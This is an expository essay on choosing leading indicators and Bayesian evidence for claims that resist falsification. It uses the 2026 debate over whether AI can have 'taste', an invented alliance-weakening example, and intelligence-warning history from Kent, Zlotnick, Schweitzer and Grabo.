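# Designing Leading Indicators for Claims That Resist Falsification

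## Predictions that no outcome can refute

A forecast is falsifiable when at least one possible event would show it to be wrong. Many forecasts about large, slow changes are not falsifiable. Forecasters and intelligence analysts usually have to judge a claim before its outcome arrives. Their main tool is the indicator, an observable event or measurement that they choose in advance because it is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, or the reverse. A leading indicator appears before the outcome that the claim is about. Factory orders, for instance, tend to fall before factory output does.

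Choosing indicators is simple for a claim such as "the bridge will open by June" but much harder for one such as "taste remains human". Many people in the technology industry said this in 2026, usually to explain what work people would still do once AI systems could write most of the code and prose.

### Who said it, and what they meant by taste

In February 2026 Paul Graham, a co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote that taste would become more important in the AI age, because when anyone can make anything, people will differ mainly in what they choose to make. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, called taste "a new core skill" at about the same time. Nguyen (2026), in *Why We Like Things*, quoted both men and described taste as the catch-all term for what is left. Nguyen found it odd that people who expect AI to write novels and prove theorems still seem convinced that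 it cannot replace taste. The software engineer Addy Osmani wrote in *Earning taste and judgment* that choosing what to build and judging whether it is any good remain "durable and ungradeable". If the skill is literally ungradeable, no test can show whether a machine has acquired it.

Others thought the claim was false. The literary scholar Leif Weatherby told Nguyen that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, already take in judgments of taste directly from literary criticism and from people's numerical ratings of their answers. In *Taste Is Not a Moat*, a software blogger granted that taste has value now but expected that value to decay, because one person's judgment is valuable only relative to AI's default output, which improves every few months. In April 2026, Anthropic even advertised its model Claude Opus 4.7 as "more tasteful", according to Axios' *AI's taste test*.

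This quarrel is partly over the meaning of "taste". In *LLMs don't have Taste Buds*, Moussa (2026) reviewed much of the debate and found that people use the word for several related notions, sometimes aesthetic preference. When Axios asked Anthropic what "tasteful" meant, a spokesperson answered that the model's work now came closer to what an experienced practitioner would consider great. Anyone could check that claim by showing the work to practitioners. Emily Segal, a brand consultant, rejected that kind of standard in The Star's *Is taste the one thing AI can't replace?*, a reprint of a New York Times article. She considers taste relative to persons and situations, so a cloned idea of good taste is bad taste by definition.

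Shawn Wang, a developer who spoke to the same reporter, instead meant the judgment of a person who guides the machine and picks from its many outputs. Carter's *Taste and the End of Scarcity* applies this sense to engineering, where a team that can produce dozens of workable designs in an afternoon has to decide which one suits the people it will affect. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has a narrower meaning, according to Axios: AI cannot yet tell which companies are the best investments, a claim that investment returns would settle within some years.

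Researchers often use "taste" to mean the ability to decide which problems matter. *TastyBench*, a project to measure research taste in language models, classifies problem selection as "strategic taste". Taste can also be a matter of social standing. The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued in 1979 that dominant classes use their preferences to keep a hierarchy in place. Nguyen remembers a start-up where colleagues trusted the senior designers, who wore Issey Miyake, for their taste as much as for their work. A machine could make all the same choices as those designers without having any standing in that office.

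A result can therefore settle one sense of a claim without affecting the others. An AI fund that beat the best venture capitalists for ten years would count against Andreessen's claim but have no bearing on Bourdieu's.

In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, written after AI systems had proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, Braverman (2026) accepts that AI can help explore and evaluate questions, but holds that a machine cannot decide what matters to *us*. He calls this point about taste categorical, and no test score could count against it. He is writing about what mathematicians *will* to happen, not forecasting what will happen to mathematics. His point therefore does not support a prediction such as that universities will keep paying people to choose problems, which could fail even if he is right.

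### How a claim survives every result

As a forecast, "taste remains human" has four features that protect it from refutation. All four also occur in claims unrelated to AI, and invented examples show them more clearly than real ones.

A prediction can be impossible to refute because its key term has no definition. A football commentator might say that a club will never win the league without "real heart". If the club wins, he can say it had heart, and if it loses, he can say it didn't. He judges heart by the result, so no result can contradict him. *AI能否拥有品味？* ("Can AI Have Taste?"), published on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网) in June 2026, comes close to this. It concedes that AI can learn any good taste whose grounds people can state, but reserves for humans the private liking that nobody can explain. If a model reproduced such a liking, its success would suggest that the liking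 was learnable after all, and so was never the kind reserved for humans.

The claim "taste remains human" also has no date. If an economist predicts that a country's currency will collapse but gives no date, ten calm years do not refute her, because she can always answer "not yet". "Taste remains human" predicts that something will not happen, so in principle one clear counterexample could refute it on any day. But "remains" might mean for the next two years or forever, so a speaker who sounded as if he meant forever can say he meant two years if a counterexample appears after that.

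A prediction can also avoid refutation if its threshold, the value at which an observation settles the matter, is not fixed in advance. Suppose a chef says that no machine will ever cook a dinner worth paying for. When diners pay for one, she explains that she meant a dinner worth a Michelin star, and when the machine's restaurant earns a star, she says that two would impress her. Each standard is reasonable alone, but she picked each one after seeing what the machine had done. *“Taste” Will Not Save You* (Su, 2026) recounts a real sequence of this kind, in which people retreated from chess to Go, from Go to art, and from art to art that is "truly creative".

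Braverman openly defends moving the goalposts, with an argument that works for valuations but not for predictions. He writes that if someone invented alchemy at noon, nobody would blame appraisers when the price of gold had collapsed by dinner. He is right about appraisers, who revise a valuation when the facts change, but an appraiser who had predicted that morning that gold would hold its price was still wrong. Mathematicians may likewise decide to value proofs less once they are easy to produce, but a mathematician who forecast that machines would never find important proofs cannot use that decision to defend the forecast.

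Auxiliary assumptions, the background conditions that a prediction needs in addition to the claim itself, can also protect a claim from refutation. Suppose a critic predicts that readers who are not told who wrote each poem will prefer poems by people to poems by a model, but the readers prefer the model's. The critic replies that the editor chose weak human poems, or that the person who wrote the model's instructions supplied the taste. Either might be true. The second excuse is unusually hard to exhaust because a person is involved in some way in nearly every machine output.

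### Popper, Duhem and Quine, Lakatos

In Vienna in 1919 the young Karl Popper described a case to the psychologist Alfred Adler that did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained it at once, without having seen the child. Popper (1957), in *Science*, set beside this a pair of cases of his own: one man pushes a child into the water to drown it, another gives his life trying to save the child. A follower of Adler could explain both men, and so could a follower of Freud, and Popper came to see this apparent strength as a weakness. Einstein's theory was different. It implied that the sun's gravity bends starlight by an amount that astronomers could measure during an eclipse, and if Eddington's expedition had found no shift, the theory would have been finished. Popper concluded that a good theory is a prohibition, and that the more it forbids, the better it is. He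 added that a confirmation should count only when the prediction was risky, meaning that without the theory people would have expected something else. (Probability theory puts a number on this idea, the likelihood ratio.)

Popper distinguished theories that became unfalsifiable from theories that always were. He thought Marx's early predictions were testable and failed, and that Marx's followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. Freud's and Adler's theories, in his view, ruled out no outcome from the start. Claims about taste can be of either kind. Andreessen's claim is testable, and its defenders would have to reinterpret it or the evidence to save it if it failed, whereas the claim that a liking is private and inexplicable never ruled out any outcome.

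Popper's demand meets a difficulty that the French physicist Pierre Duhem had set out in 1906 and the American philosopher W. V. Quine took further in 1951: nobody ever tests a hypothesis alone. To derive an observation O from a hypothesis H, a scientist also needs assumptions A₁, A₂ and so on about the instruments and the conditions. The prediction really has the form

(H and A₁ and A₂ and …) → O.

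If O fails to appear, the scientist can infer that at least one item in the bracket is false, but cannot tell from logic alone which one. Duhem's example was Foucault's 1850 measurement, which showed that light travels more slowly in water than in air. Newton's particle theory of light implied the reverse. Duhem pointed out that a physicist determined to keep the particle theory could have given up some other proposition used in the derivation. Quine made a broader claim: people can hold on to any statement if they make large enough changes elsewhere in their beliefs.

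So the critic with the poems commits no logical error. Popper knew that scientists may answer a failed prediction by changing an auxiliary hypothesis and keeping the theory. According to the encyclopedia article *Karl Popper*, he asked that any such change aim at new predictions that could also fail.

Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher at the London School of Economics, made that condition the centre of his account. He judged whole series of theories, which he called research programmes, by how their revisions turn out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, a programme is progressive when its revisions predict facts that neither its rivals nor conventional wisdom would lead anyone to expect, and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating when its defenders only explain awkward facts after the event. Lakatos's example of a degenerating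 programme was Marxism, whose followers had expected the first socialist revolution in the most industrialised society and found reasons afterwards why it had happened in Russia. By contrast, when Uranus strayed from its calculated path, Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's laws and dropped the assumption that astronomers knew of all the planets. His revision predicted where an unknown planet would be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune there.

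The critic's excuse may pass or fail this test, depending on what he adds to it. He might add that if the taste came from the person who wrote the instructions, then instructions from people with no feeling for poetry should produce worse poems. That prediction rules out some results, and an editor could test it. If the critic adds nothing, the excuse only protects his claim from refutation.

Lakatos studied the same kind of rescue in mathematics. According to Euler's formula, the number of vertices of any polyhedron, minus its edges, plus its faces, is two. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a solid shaped like a picture frame, with 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces, gives zero. A defender can save the formula by restricting it to "normal" polyhedra, those without holes. If the defender keeps adding restrictions like this, the claim eventually becomes that the formula holds for every polyhedron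 for which it holds. "The kind of taste that machines cannot learn remains human" is a tautology of the same kind.

Lakatos was more lenient than Popper in allowing scientists to shield their central assumptions for long periods and in thinking that a degenerating programme could recover. His test therefore rarely produces a final verdict by the day a question closes, when a forecaster has to report.

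### Wording that can be scored

Vague probability words protect a forecast from refutation as well as vague nouns do. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates through most of the 1950s and 1960s, learned this from a 1951 estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". When a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase meant, Kent put the chance of an attack at about 65 percent. This startled the official, who had read it as much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the sentence with him, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. Without an agreed meaning, nobody could have scored the estimate, whether or not the attack came. Kent's essay *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) proposed fixed ranges, with "probable" meaning 75 percent, give or take about 12 points.

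The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts often explain away failed predictions. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected numerical forecasts from 284 experts on questions with checkable answers, then returned to many of the experts once the outcomes were known. Those who had been confidently wrong often kept their views, saying that the predicted event had almost happened or that they had only got the timing wrong. Pundits seldom need these defences because their predictions are usually too vague to be refuted. *Superforecasting* (2015), by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, discusses an open letter from November 2010 in which a group of economists and investors warned that the Federal Reserve's bond purchases risked "currency debasement and inflation". Inflation stayed low for years, but the letter had given no date or rate of inflation. When Bloomberg reporters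 contacted the signatories in 2014, those who replied stood by it.

Ronald Howard, who helped to found decision analysis at Stanford University, proposed a test that catches such faults before anyone makes the forecast. A question passes if a clairvoyant who knows every future event and measurement, but cannot interpret vague wording, could answer it without asking what it means. "Will taste remain human?" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask whose taste, in whose judgment and until when. The following invented question comes closer, because the clairvoyant could answer it by looking up the result: "In the blind comparison of 100 pairs of new short stories that a named magazine will publish by 31 December 2028, will its reader panel prefer the human-written story in at least 60 pairs?"

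The threshold in that question is 60, and the forecaster sets it before the panel meets. The resolution criteria are the written rules that specify which source, date and value settle the question. They also cover details the question has no room for, such as how to count ties and what happens if the magazine cancels the comparison. The number 60 makes sense only against a rival hypothesis, the specific alternative that the forecaster is testing the claim against. If the rival is that readers have no preference, the panel should choose the human story in about 50 pairs, and chance would produce 60 or more only about three times in a hundred. A forecaster testing the claim against the rival that readers prefer the machine's stories would want a different threshold.

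A question can pass Howard's test, and so be answerable, without being relevant. The short-story panel is relevant to taste in the sense of aesthetic preference. Segal would deny that a panel's majority can measure even that, and Braverman's argument does not depend on what readers think of short stories.

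## What makes an observation count for or against a claim

Forecasters choose an indicator because it is more probable if a claim is true than if its rival is, or the reverse. Probability theory uses the size of that difference to measure how far the observation should change their belief. One example is the claim "The alliance is weakening", which commentators often make about military alliances and seldom define. Its rival is that the alliance is as strong as before. Suppose for now that everyone agrees what "weakening" means.

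### Bayes' rule in odds form

A forecaster who follows the alliance thinks, before she looks at any new evidence, that the claim has a probability of 0.6. This starting figure is her prior probability. She chooses an indicator: the allies cut their joint military exercises by at least a quarter this year. She judges that such a cut has a probability of 0.7 if the alliance is weakening and 0.2 if it is not. (These numbers, like the others about the alliance, are invented.)

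Bayes' rule, which goes back to an essay by the clergyman Thomas Bayes, published in 1763, gives the size of the change she should make. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Her prior odds are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. The rule is

odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. For the cut in exercises, it is 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5. If the cut happens, her odds become 1.5 × 3.5 = 5.25, a probability of 5.25 / 6.25 = 0.84. If the year ends without a cut, the ratio is 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375, so her odds fall to about 0.56 and her probability to 0.36.

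In informal arguments, people tend to consider only how likely an observation is if the claim is true. For example, "Allies always cut their exercises when they drift apart" describes only allies that are drifting apart. A cut supports the claim that an alliance is drifting apart only if sound alliances cut their exercises less often.

The CIA tried this method on intelligence questions. In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, Jack Zlotnick described how the agency's analysts judged only the likelihood ratio of each new item of evidence, while a machine updated the odds. He thought this made analysts less defensive, because they had to suppose each hypothesis true in turn and never had to restate or defend a conclusion.

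### Why no indicator can only confirm

Before the year begins, the forecaster can work out how likely she is to see the cut. She thinks the alliance is weakening with probability 0.6. The cut has probability 0.7 if it is and 0.2 if it isn't, so its overall probability is (0.6 × 0.7) + (0.4 × 0.2) = 0.5. Her probability that the alliance is weakening is therefore equally likely to rise to 0.84 or fall to 0.36, and the average of the two is 0.6, her starting probability.

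This holds for any numbers. Write H for the claim and E for the observation. Then

P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E) = P(H).

If seeing a piece of evidence would raise someone's belief in a claim, failing to see it has to lower that belief. Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* illustrates this with the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631. Accusers took a wicked life as proof of witchcraft, and a virtuous life too, because they said witches like to appear virtuous. A commentator makes the same mistake if he reads quarrels between allies as a sign that their alliance is weakening and a friendly summit as an attempt to hide it. He can hold either view, but if he holds both, he will conclude that the alliance is weakening whatever the allies do.

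The two possible changes in confidence need not be equal in size. If the forecaster were already 95 percent sure of the claim and expected the cut, seeing it could raise her confidence only slightly, while its absence would lower her confidence substantially.

The rule can also check whether a forecaster's own estimates are consistent. In *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, Molly (2025) describes a hypothetical expert who first gives a final event a probability of 10 percent. The expert then estimates how likely a related earlier event is, and how likely the final event would be with and without it. The weighted average of those conditional estimates is 13 percent, which is inconsistent with the original 10 percent. Molly treats the gap as useful evidence that thinking about the earlier event changed the expert's mind.

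People easily forget that it is also evidence when an event doesn't happen. Nicholas Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, an account of CIA reports on possible wars in the 1970s, notes that news covers events and rarely reports that nothing changed. When it seemed necessary, his group partly corrected for this by adding an item that asked how likely it was, under each hypothesis, that *only* the listed events would have occurred. A forecaster can solve the problem more simply by giving her indicator a closing date, because she then has to record a "no" if the event hasn't happened by that date.

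### Vivid signs and repeated signs

Diagnosticity is how strongly an observation separates a claim from its rival, and the likelihood ratio measures it. An observation can be typical of a claim and still have almost no diagnosticity. Suppose the leaders of two allied countries quarrel in public. A forecaster gives this a probability of 0.9 if the alliance is weakening and 0.85 if it is not, because sound allies quarrel too. The likelihood ratio is 1.06, so the quarrel raises her belief that the alliance is weakening only from 0.6 to 0.61.

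In Schweitzer's worked example, an Israeli finance minister said on the radio that the nation's economic situation was one of war and scarcity. An analyst might be 99 percent sure that the minister would say so if Israel was planning to attack Syria, but also think it 80 percent likely if no attack was coming. Because the remark is likely in both cases, it raises the probability of an attack only from 0.10 to 0.12.

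Repetition also misleads when one indicator depends on another. Suppose the forecaster also watches the number of troops who take part in joint exercises, and gives a sharp fall the same probabilities, 0.7 and 0.2. If both numbers fall and she multiplies by 3.5 twice, her odds rise to about 18.4 and her belief to 0.95. But fewer exercises almost guarantee fewer troops taking part. If the troop figure always falls when exercises are cut, then once she has seen the cut, the fall in troops is certain under either hypothesis. Its ratio is 1, and her belief should stay at 0.84.

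Most pairs lie between these cases. Given that the number of exercises has already fallen, she might put the probability of a fall in troops at 0.9 if the alliance is weakening and 0.75 if it is not, because sound allies sometimes hold fewer but larger exercises. The fall in troops then adds a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, which raises her belief to 0.86. She may multiply the original ratios only if the indicators are conditionally independent, which means that under each hypothesis, seeing one does not change the probability of the other.

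If she treated five newspaper stories about a single cut as five independent signs, she would end above 0.998. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, warned that including the same information twice doubles its effect, and they recommended statistical rules that weight each variable by what it adds to the others. Schweitzer's group had no data for such rules, so it told analysts to rate only one of any two items they thought overlapped.

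Some observations influence the outcome instead of merely reflecting it. A foreign minister may warn that an alliance must not fray in order to keep it from fraying. A forecaster who considers only that ministers give such speeches mostly when alliances are in trouble would raise her probability of a split and overlook the speech's own effect. Zlotnick found the same problem with President Kennedy's public warnings in 1962 against placing missiles in Cuba, which an uncritical use of Bayes' rule would count as evidence that missiles were coming. In such cases, he advised analysts to skip the likelihoods, imagine that the odds were even before the speech, and estimate directly what they would be after it.

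### Choosing an indicator in advance

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation, once made, counts for or against a claim. To choose what to watch, a forecaster also has to consider how likely she is to see each possible observation. Information theory combines the two in mutual information, or expected information, which is the average amount by which the indicator will reduce her uncertainty about the claim.

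Uncertainty about a yes-or-no claim with probability p is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

in units called bits. It is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and zero when the answer is certain. At her prior of 0.6 the forecaster has 0.97 bits of uncertainty. If she sees the cut in exercises she will have h(0.84) = 0.63 bits, and if she does not she will have h(0.36) = 0.94. Since each result has probability 0.5, she expects to have 0.79 bits left. The indicator's expected information is 0.97 − 0.79, or about 0.18 bits.

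The table compares this with three other indicators, all from the same prior of 0.6.

| Indicator | Probability if weakening | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio | Belief if seen | Belief if not seen | Expected information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public support for the alliance falls in polls | 0.55 | 0.35 | 1.6 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| Allies cut joint exercises by a quarter | 0.70 | 0.20 | 3.5 | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
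| Leaders quarrel in public | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.06 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.004 |
| A member gives formal notice of leaving | 0.30 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.998 | 0.51 | 0.15 |

A formal notice of leaving would nearly settle the matter, but it has less expected information than the cut in exercises, because she will probably not see one and its absence proves little. The quarrel has about 1/45 as much expected information as the cut.

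Forecasting studies use scores of this kind to rank possible questions. Molly's post includes a short program that calculates the score, but it labels its output as bits while using base-10 logarithms. For the cut in exercises it would return 0.055, which must be multiplied by 3.32 to get 0.18 bits. The choice of base doesn't affect the ranking of indicators.

Mutual information depends on the prior and on what the forecaster already knows. Once she has seen the cut in exercises, she learns little more from the troop figure. Mutual information also doesn't account for how bad a mistake would be for her or how early the sign appears.

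### Early signs, costs and thresholds

Indicators with longer lead times usually have lower likelihood ratios. Public support for an alliance may fall in polls years before its members stop cooperating, but it also falls for unrelated reasons. A member's notice of withdrawal is stronger evidence because it has few innocent explanations, but a forecaster who waits for evidence that strong tends to get it too late to give much warning.

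The pattern has exceptions. Zlotnick described a large country that threatens a small neighbour and then moves troops to the border. In hindsight, the troops look like decisive evidence of invasion. But for an analyst at the time, earlier threats and propaganda had already ruled out the possibility that the large country wanted nothing. The remaining alternative was that it wanted to frighten its neighbour without invading. A country with that aim would move troops too, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1 even though the invasion was near.

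Old evidence also loses force because the hypothesis changes over time. A cut in exercises four years ago is better evidence that the alliance was weakening then than that it is weakening this year. Schweitzer's group, which kept asking about the next 30 days, dropped older ratings and recalculated from a fixed span of recent evidence.

A warning also needs a stated horizon. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026) examines warnings of climate tipping points, abrupt changes that are hard to reverse, and argues that nobody can measure the skill of a prediction that has no timescale. It adds that the costs of a missed event and of a false alarm both depend on the lead time, and that warnings further ahead call for more caution because people know less about the options and costs they will face. It also notes that nobody needs a warning to take an action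 that costs nothing.

The consequences of missed events and false alarms matter most when the event is rare. Suppose that 5 percent of alliances weaken in a typical year. A forecaster who knows nothing else about an alliance should use this base rate as her prior. Out of 1,000 alliances, 50 are weakening, and 35 of those cut their exercises. Of the 950 sound ones, 190 also cut theirs. So only 35 of the 225 alliances that cut exercises, about 16 percent, are weakening. The forecaster will judge 795 of the 1,000 correctly if she raises an alarm at every cut, and 950 if she never raises one.

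Psychologists faced this problem with diagnostic tests. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, compared tests with base rates and complained that published studies almost never reported base rates, so readers could not tell whether a test beat decisions made without it. *Toward robust early-warning models* (2015) describes a similar problem in predicting financial crises. When crises are rare and the model is imperfect, a policymaker can easily be better off giving the same answer every time.

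But a count of correct judgments treats a missed crisis as no worse than a false alarm. If the two differ in cost, the forecaster should raise the alarm when

likelihood ratio > (odds against the claim) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

At a base rate of 5 percent, the odds against the claim are 19 to 1. A cut in exercises, with its likelihood ratio of 3.5, justifies an alarm only if a miss is more than about 5.4 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is more than about 51 times as bad, she should raise the alarm even when no cut occurs, since the absence of a cut has a ratio of 0.375. The indicator can change her decision only if a miss is between 5.4 and 51 times as bad as a false alarm. For an embassy that must budget for a war, the figure may well be outside that range, and for a newspaper columnist it is probably below it.

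Most indicators are quantities, such as the percentage by which exercises fell, so the forecaster also has to set a threshold. Lowering it from a quarter to a tenth would flag more weakening alliances, but also more sound ones. Swets and colleagues gave an example from breast cancer screening. Doctors who call for follow-up whenever the estimated probability of cancer reaches 0.05 might catch 80 percent of cancers and wrongly alarm 20 percent of healthy women. At 0.02, they might catch 95 percent and wrongly alarm 50 percent. Changing the threshold does not make the test more accurate, and the choice depends on the harm of each error.

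*Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) measures such a trade-off in a model that warns of rare episodes in individual financial securities. The model caught 11.5 percent of episodes when its threshold was set for half a false alert per security per year, 24.1 percent at one, and 42.5 percent at two. The median warning also lengthened, from 5.4 to 6.5 trading days, though the model still missed most episodes. The actual number of false alerts differed from the target, for example 1.64 a year instead of 2, because the threshold had been fixed on earlier data.

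Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, found that common indicators of collapse in natural systems, such as rising variance, can have high error rates even under favourable conditions, and noted that people who proposed such indicators rarely estimated those rates. Someone watching a single alliance has far less data than an ecologist with a long time series, so her error rates are probably higher and certainly harder to measure.

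### Whether the indicator measures what the claim means

People disagree about what it means for an alliance to "weaken." One diplomat may mean that the allies would be slower to fight for each other, and another that they consult each other less. Nobody can measure either of these directly, so the number of joint exercises is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for them.

Psychologists have the same difficulty with anxiety and intelligence. Cronbach and Meehl gave the classic account in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They define a construct as an attribute that researchers postulate and assume a test reflects. Construct validity is how well the test reflects that attribute, and it is in question whenever no single measurement adequately defines the attribute. Hours since the last meal, for example, do not adequately define hunger, because they leave out how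 much energy the animal has used.

They proposed testing the proxy against a set of expected relations, which they called a nomological network. The network consists of stated laws that connect the construct to observable things and to other constructs. They imagined a test whose scores correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. If scores also correlate with friends' ratings of how tense a student is, and hardly at all with social class or career aims, ambition becomes a poor explanation.

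The alliance forecaster can do the same. If joint exercises shrink because the allies trust each other less, the allies should also share less intelligence and buy fewer weapons together, while each country's own exercises continue as before. If the national exercises shrink just as much, the cause is probably tight budgets.

She had already included that possibility in her 0.2. Suppose sound allies have tight budgets a quarter of the time, and cut joint exercises with probability 0.65 when budgets are tight and 0.05 when they are normal. The average is 0.25 × 0.65 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.2. She then learns that budgets are tight. If tight budgets do not bear on the claim, and a weakening alliance would still cut with probability 0.7, the likelihood ratio drops from 3.5 to about 1.08, and the cut raises her probability only from 0.60 to 0.62. In this calculation, a poor proxy has a high probability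 of appearing even when the claim is false.

Cronbach and Meehl thought a vague construct could become more precise. People first judged temperature by touch. They came to trust the mercury thermometer partly because it agreed with touch, then found it so much more regular that touch became the inferior measure. But Cronbach and Meehl also noted that if one researcher takes aggressiveness to mean only open assault and another includes hidden hostility, the evidence that convinces the second that a test works will convince the first that it does not. For the same reason, two diplomats who mean different things by "weakening" need separate indicators.

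When a prediction fails, Cronbach and Meehl allowed the researcher to blame the test, the theory or the design of the study. A researcher who changes the theory must then test the new version on fresh data, much as Popper and Lakatos required. Successful predictions about very different kinds of behaviour should count for more than several about similar behaviour. In Bayesian terms, if the claim is false, a single other cause is less likely to explain all the results when the indicators are diverse.

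The advice is demanding. According to Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, the construct validity of many popular psychological measures remains unknown because few researchers do this work. A forecaster who checks two or three expected relations for her proxy does more than many published studies did.

### Risky predictions

Meehl later argued that psychologists had been choosing predictions that were too easy. In *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* (1978), he imagined having a theory of climate. If it predicts that it will rain at some time next April, and it does, nobody is impressed. If it predicts rain on seven days of the month, and it rains on exactly seven, people may still call it luck. If it correctly predicts which seven days, they start to pay attention. Someone who knew only that seven of the thirty days would be wet would have about one chance in two million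 of guessing which. Meehl pointed out that Popper and the Bayesians agree here. What Popper calls a risky prediction is, for a Bayesian, an observation that was improbable before anyone considered the theory.

A risky prediction that succeeds can support the alliance claim more than an easy one. Suppose the forecaster predicts that trade between the allies will fall next year, and trade falls about half the time anyway. Even if the claim made a fall certain, the ratio could not exceed 2, and her belief could not rise above 0.75. Suppose instead that she predicts a fall of between 12 and 15 percent, which happens by chance perhaps 3 percent of the time. If the claim gives that range a probability of 0.6, the ratio is 20, and success would raise her belief to 0.97.

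Predicting a narrow range does not by itself raise the ratio. If the claim gives that range a probability of only 0.06, the ratio is 2 again. A vague claim does not justify a high probability for a narrow range, so making a claim precise is largely the same work as finding strong indicators for it.

Meehl thought that easy predictions explained why theories in the "soft" parts of psychology were seldom refuted or established. His example was the "risky shift", the idea that groups take bigger risks than individuals. One reviewer went through 196 papers from the 1960s and concluded that psychologists still did not know how real groups compared with individuals. Twelve years later, Meehl (1990) again complained that experimenters lose interest in such theories and hardly ever discard them as false.

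He also recognised that the background assumptions of a social scientist's test are often as doubtful as the theory. Such doubt weakens the evidence a test provides. Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the published exercise figures are unreliable, in which case they would show a cut with probability 0.45 whatever the state of the alliance. The probability of a reported cut becomes 0.60 if the claim is true and 0.30 if it is false. The ratio falls from 3.5 to 2, and a reported cut raises her probability for the claim to 0.75 instead of 0.84. Because she states the doubt beforehand, it weakens the evidence whichever way the result goes, whereas a defender who raises it only after an unwelcome result discounts only the evidence against the claim.

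### The objection that the numbers are invented

One objection is that nobody knows whether the probability of a cut in exercises is 0.2 or 0.3 when an alliance is sound, so the final 0.84 is a guess. Zlotnick reported a similar objection from colleagues at the CIA, who said that analysts were bound to disagree about the exact figures. He gave the Bayesians' reply that analysts who write in words disagree just as much, and that hiding the disagreement doesn't make it less harmful. He added that people who bet have always expressed their uncertainty in numbers.

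Writing down their numbers lets two people find out where they differ. Suppose a second forecaster shares the prior of 0.6 and the 0.7, but puts the probability of a cut in a sound alliance at 0.6. After the same cut, the first forecaster is at 0.84 and the second at 0.64. If they used only words, the first would call the alliance "clearly fraying" and the second would call that alarmist. With the numbers written down, they can see that they disagree about how often sound alliances cut their exercises, and the history of past alliances can at least narrow that down. Schweitzer listed this among the benefits of the CIA project, where apparent differences of opinion often turned out to be differences over the meaning of certain items. Molly adds that two people may disagree about whether two questions are redundant, which is a dispute about correlation.

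The forecaster can also test how sensitive her conclusion is to each guess. Moving the 0.7 by a tenth either way puts her belief after a cut between 0.82 and 0.86, while moving the 0.2 by as much puts it between 0.78 and 0.91. Because the 0.2 matters more, she should spend her research time on sound alliances, which people who worry about weakening ones seldom study. For the public quarrel, lowering the 0.9 to 0.8 reverses the direction of the evidence, so she should not rely on it. If she varies everything at once, with the prior between 0.4 and 0.75, the 0.7 between 0.6 and 0.8, and the 0.2 between 0.1 and 0.35, her final belief could be anywhere from 0.53 to 0.96. She can therefore conclude that the claim is more likely than not, but she can't justify a figure as precise as 84 percent.

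The reply has limits. Forecasters who share a wrong assumption will agree on a wrong number, and no sensitivity check will reveal the error unless one of them thinks to vary that assumption. Schweitzer warned that readers tend to think a figure is more precise than it is. He also found that a few analysts skewed their ratings to get the result they wanted, at least while the published charts named them. Even a sincere probability of exactly zero is dangerous, because no later evidence can raise it.

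Sometimes a forecaster cannot estimate these probabilities even roughly. If a commentator claims that an alliance is weakening but cannot say whether that would make a cut in exercises more or less probable, his claim implies nothing about exercises. If he cannot say for any event the forecaster can name, the claim is unfalsifiable. Schweitzer's group ran into this problem with questions such as the future pattern of relations in the Middle East, which it could handle only by recasting them as sets of specific outcomes. Schweitzer saw the danger that a question recast this way may become so simple that nobody cares about the answer.

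## How intelligence services build indicator lists

A forecaster has to think of an indicator before she can weigh it with Bayes' rule. Intelligence agencies have been listing possible indicators since about 1948, when the Soviet blockade of Berlin made the United States and its allies fear a surprise attack. They call this practice indications and warning, and it deals mostly with claims that a hostile state is preparing to use force. These claims are hard to check in advance because the people who know the answer are hiding it.

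### Grabo and the Watch Committee

North Korea's invasion of South Korea in June 1950 caught the US intelligence agencies largely by surprise. Within weeks they formed an interagency group, soon named the Watch Committee, which met at least once a week and reported to senior intelligence and policy officials. The committee lasted 25 years, and for most of that time a full-time staff, the National Indications Center, did its research. Cynthia Grabo, a member of that staff, describes it in *Warning Intelligence* (1987). In 1972 the Defense Intelligence Agency published her handbook for analysts as a classified document, and two more volumes followed. Her *Anticipating Surprise* (2002) is a condensed version of all three that is available to the public.

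In *The Warning Renaissance*, a study for the National Intelligence University, Proctor (2024) calls the handbook the most comprehensive work on the nature of warning. He also found that the agencies still do not agree on what "warning" means.

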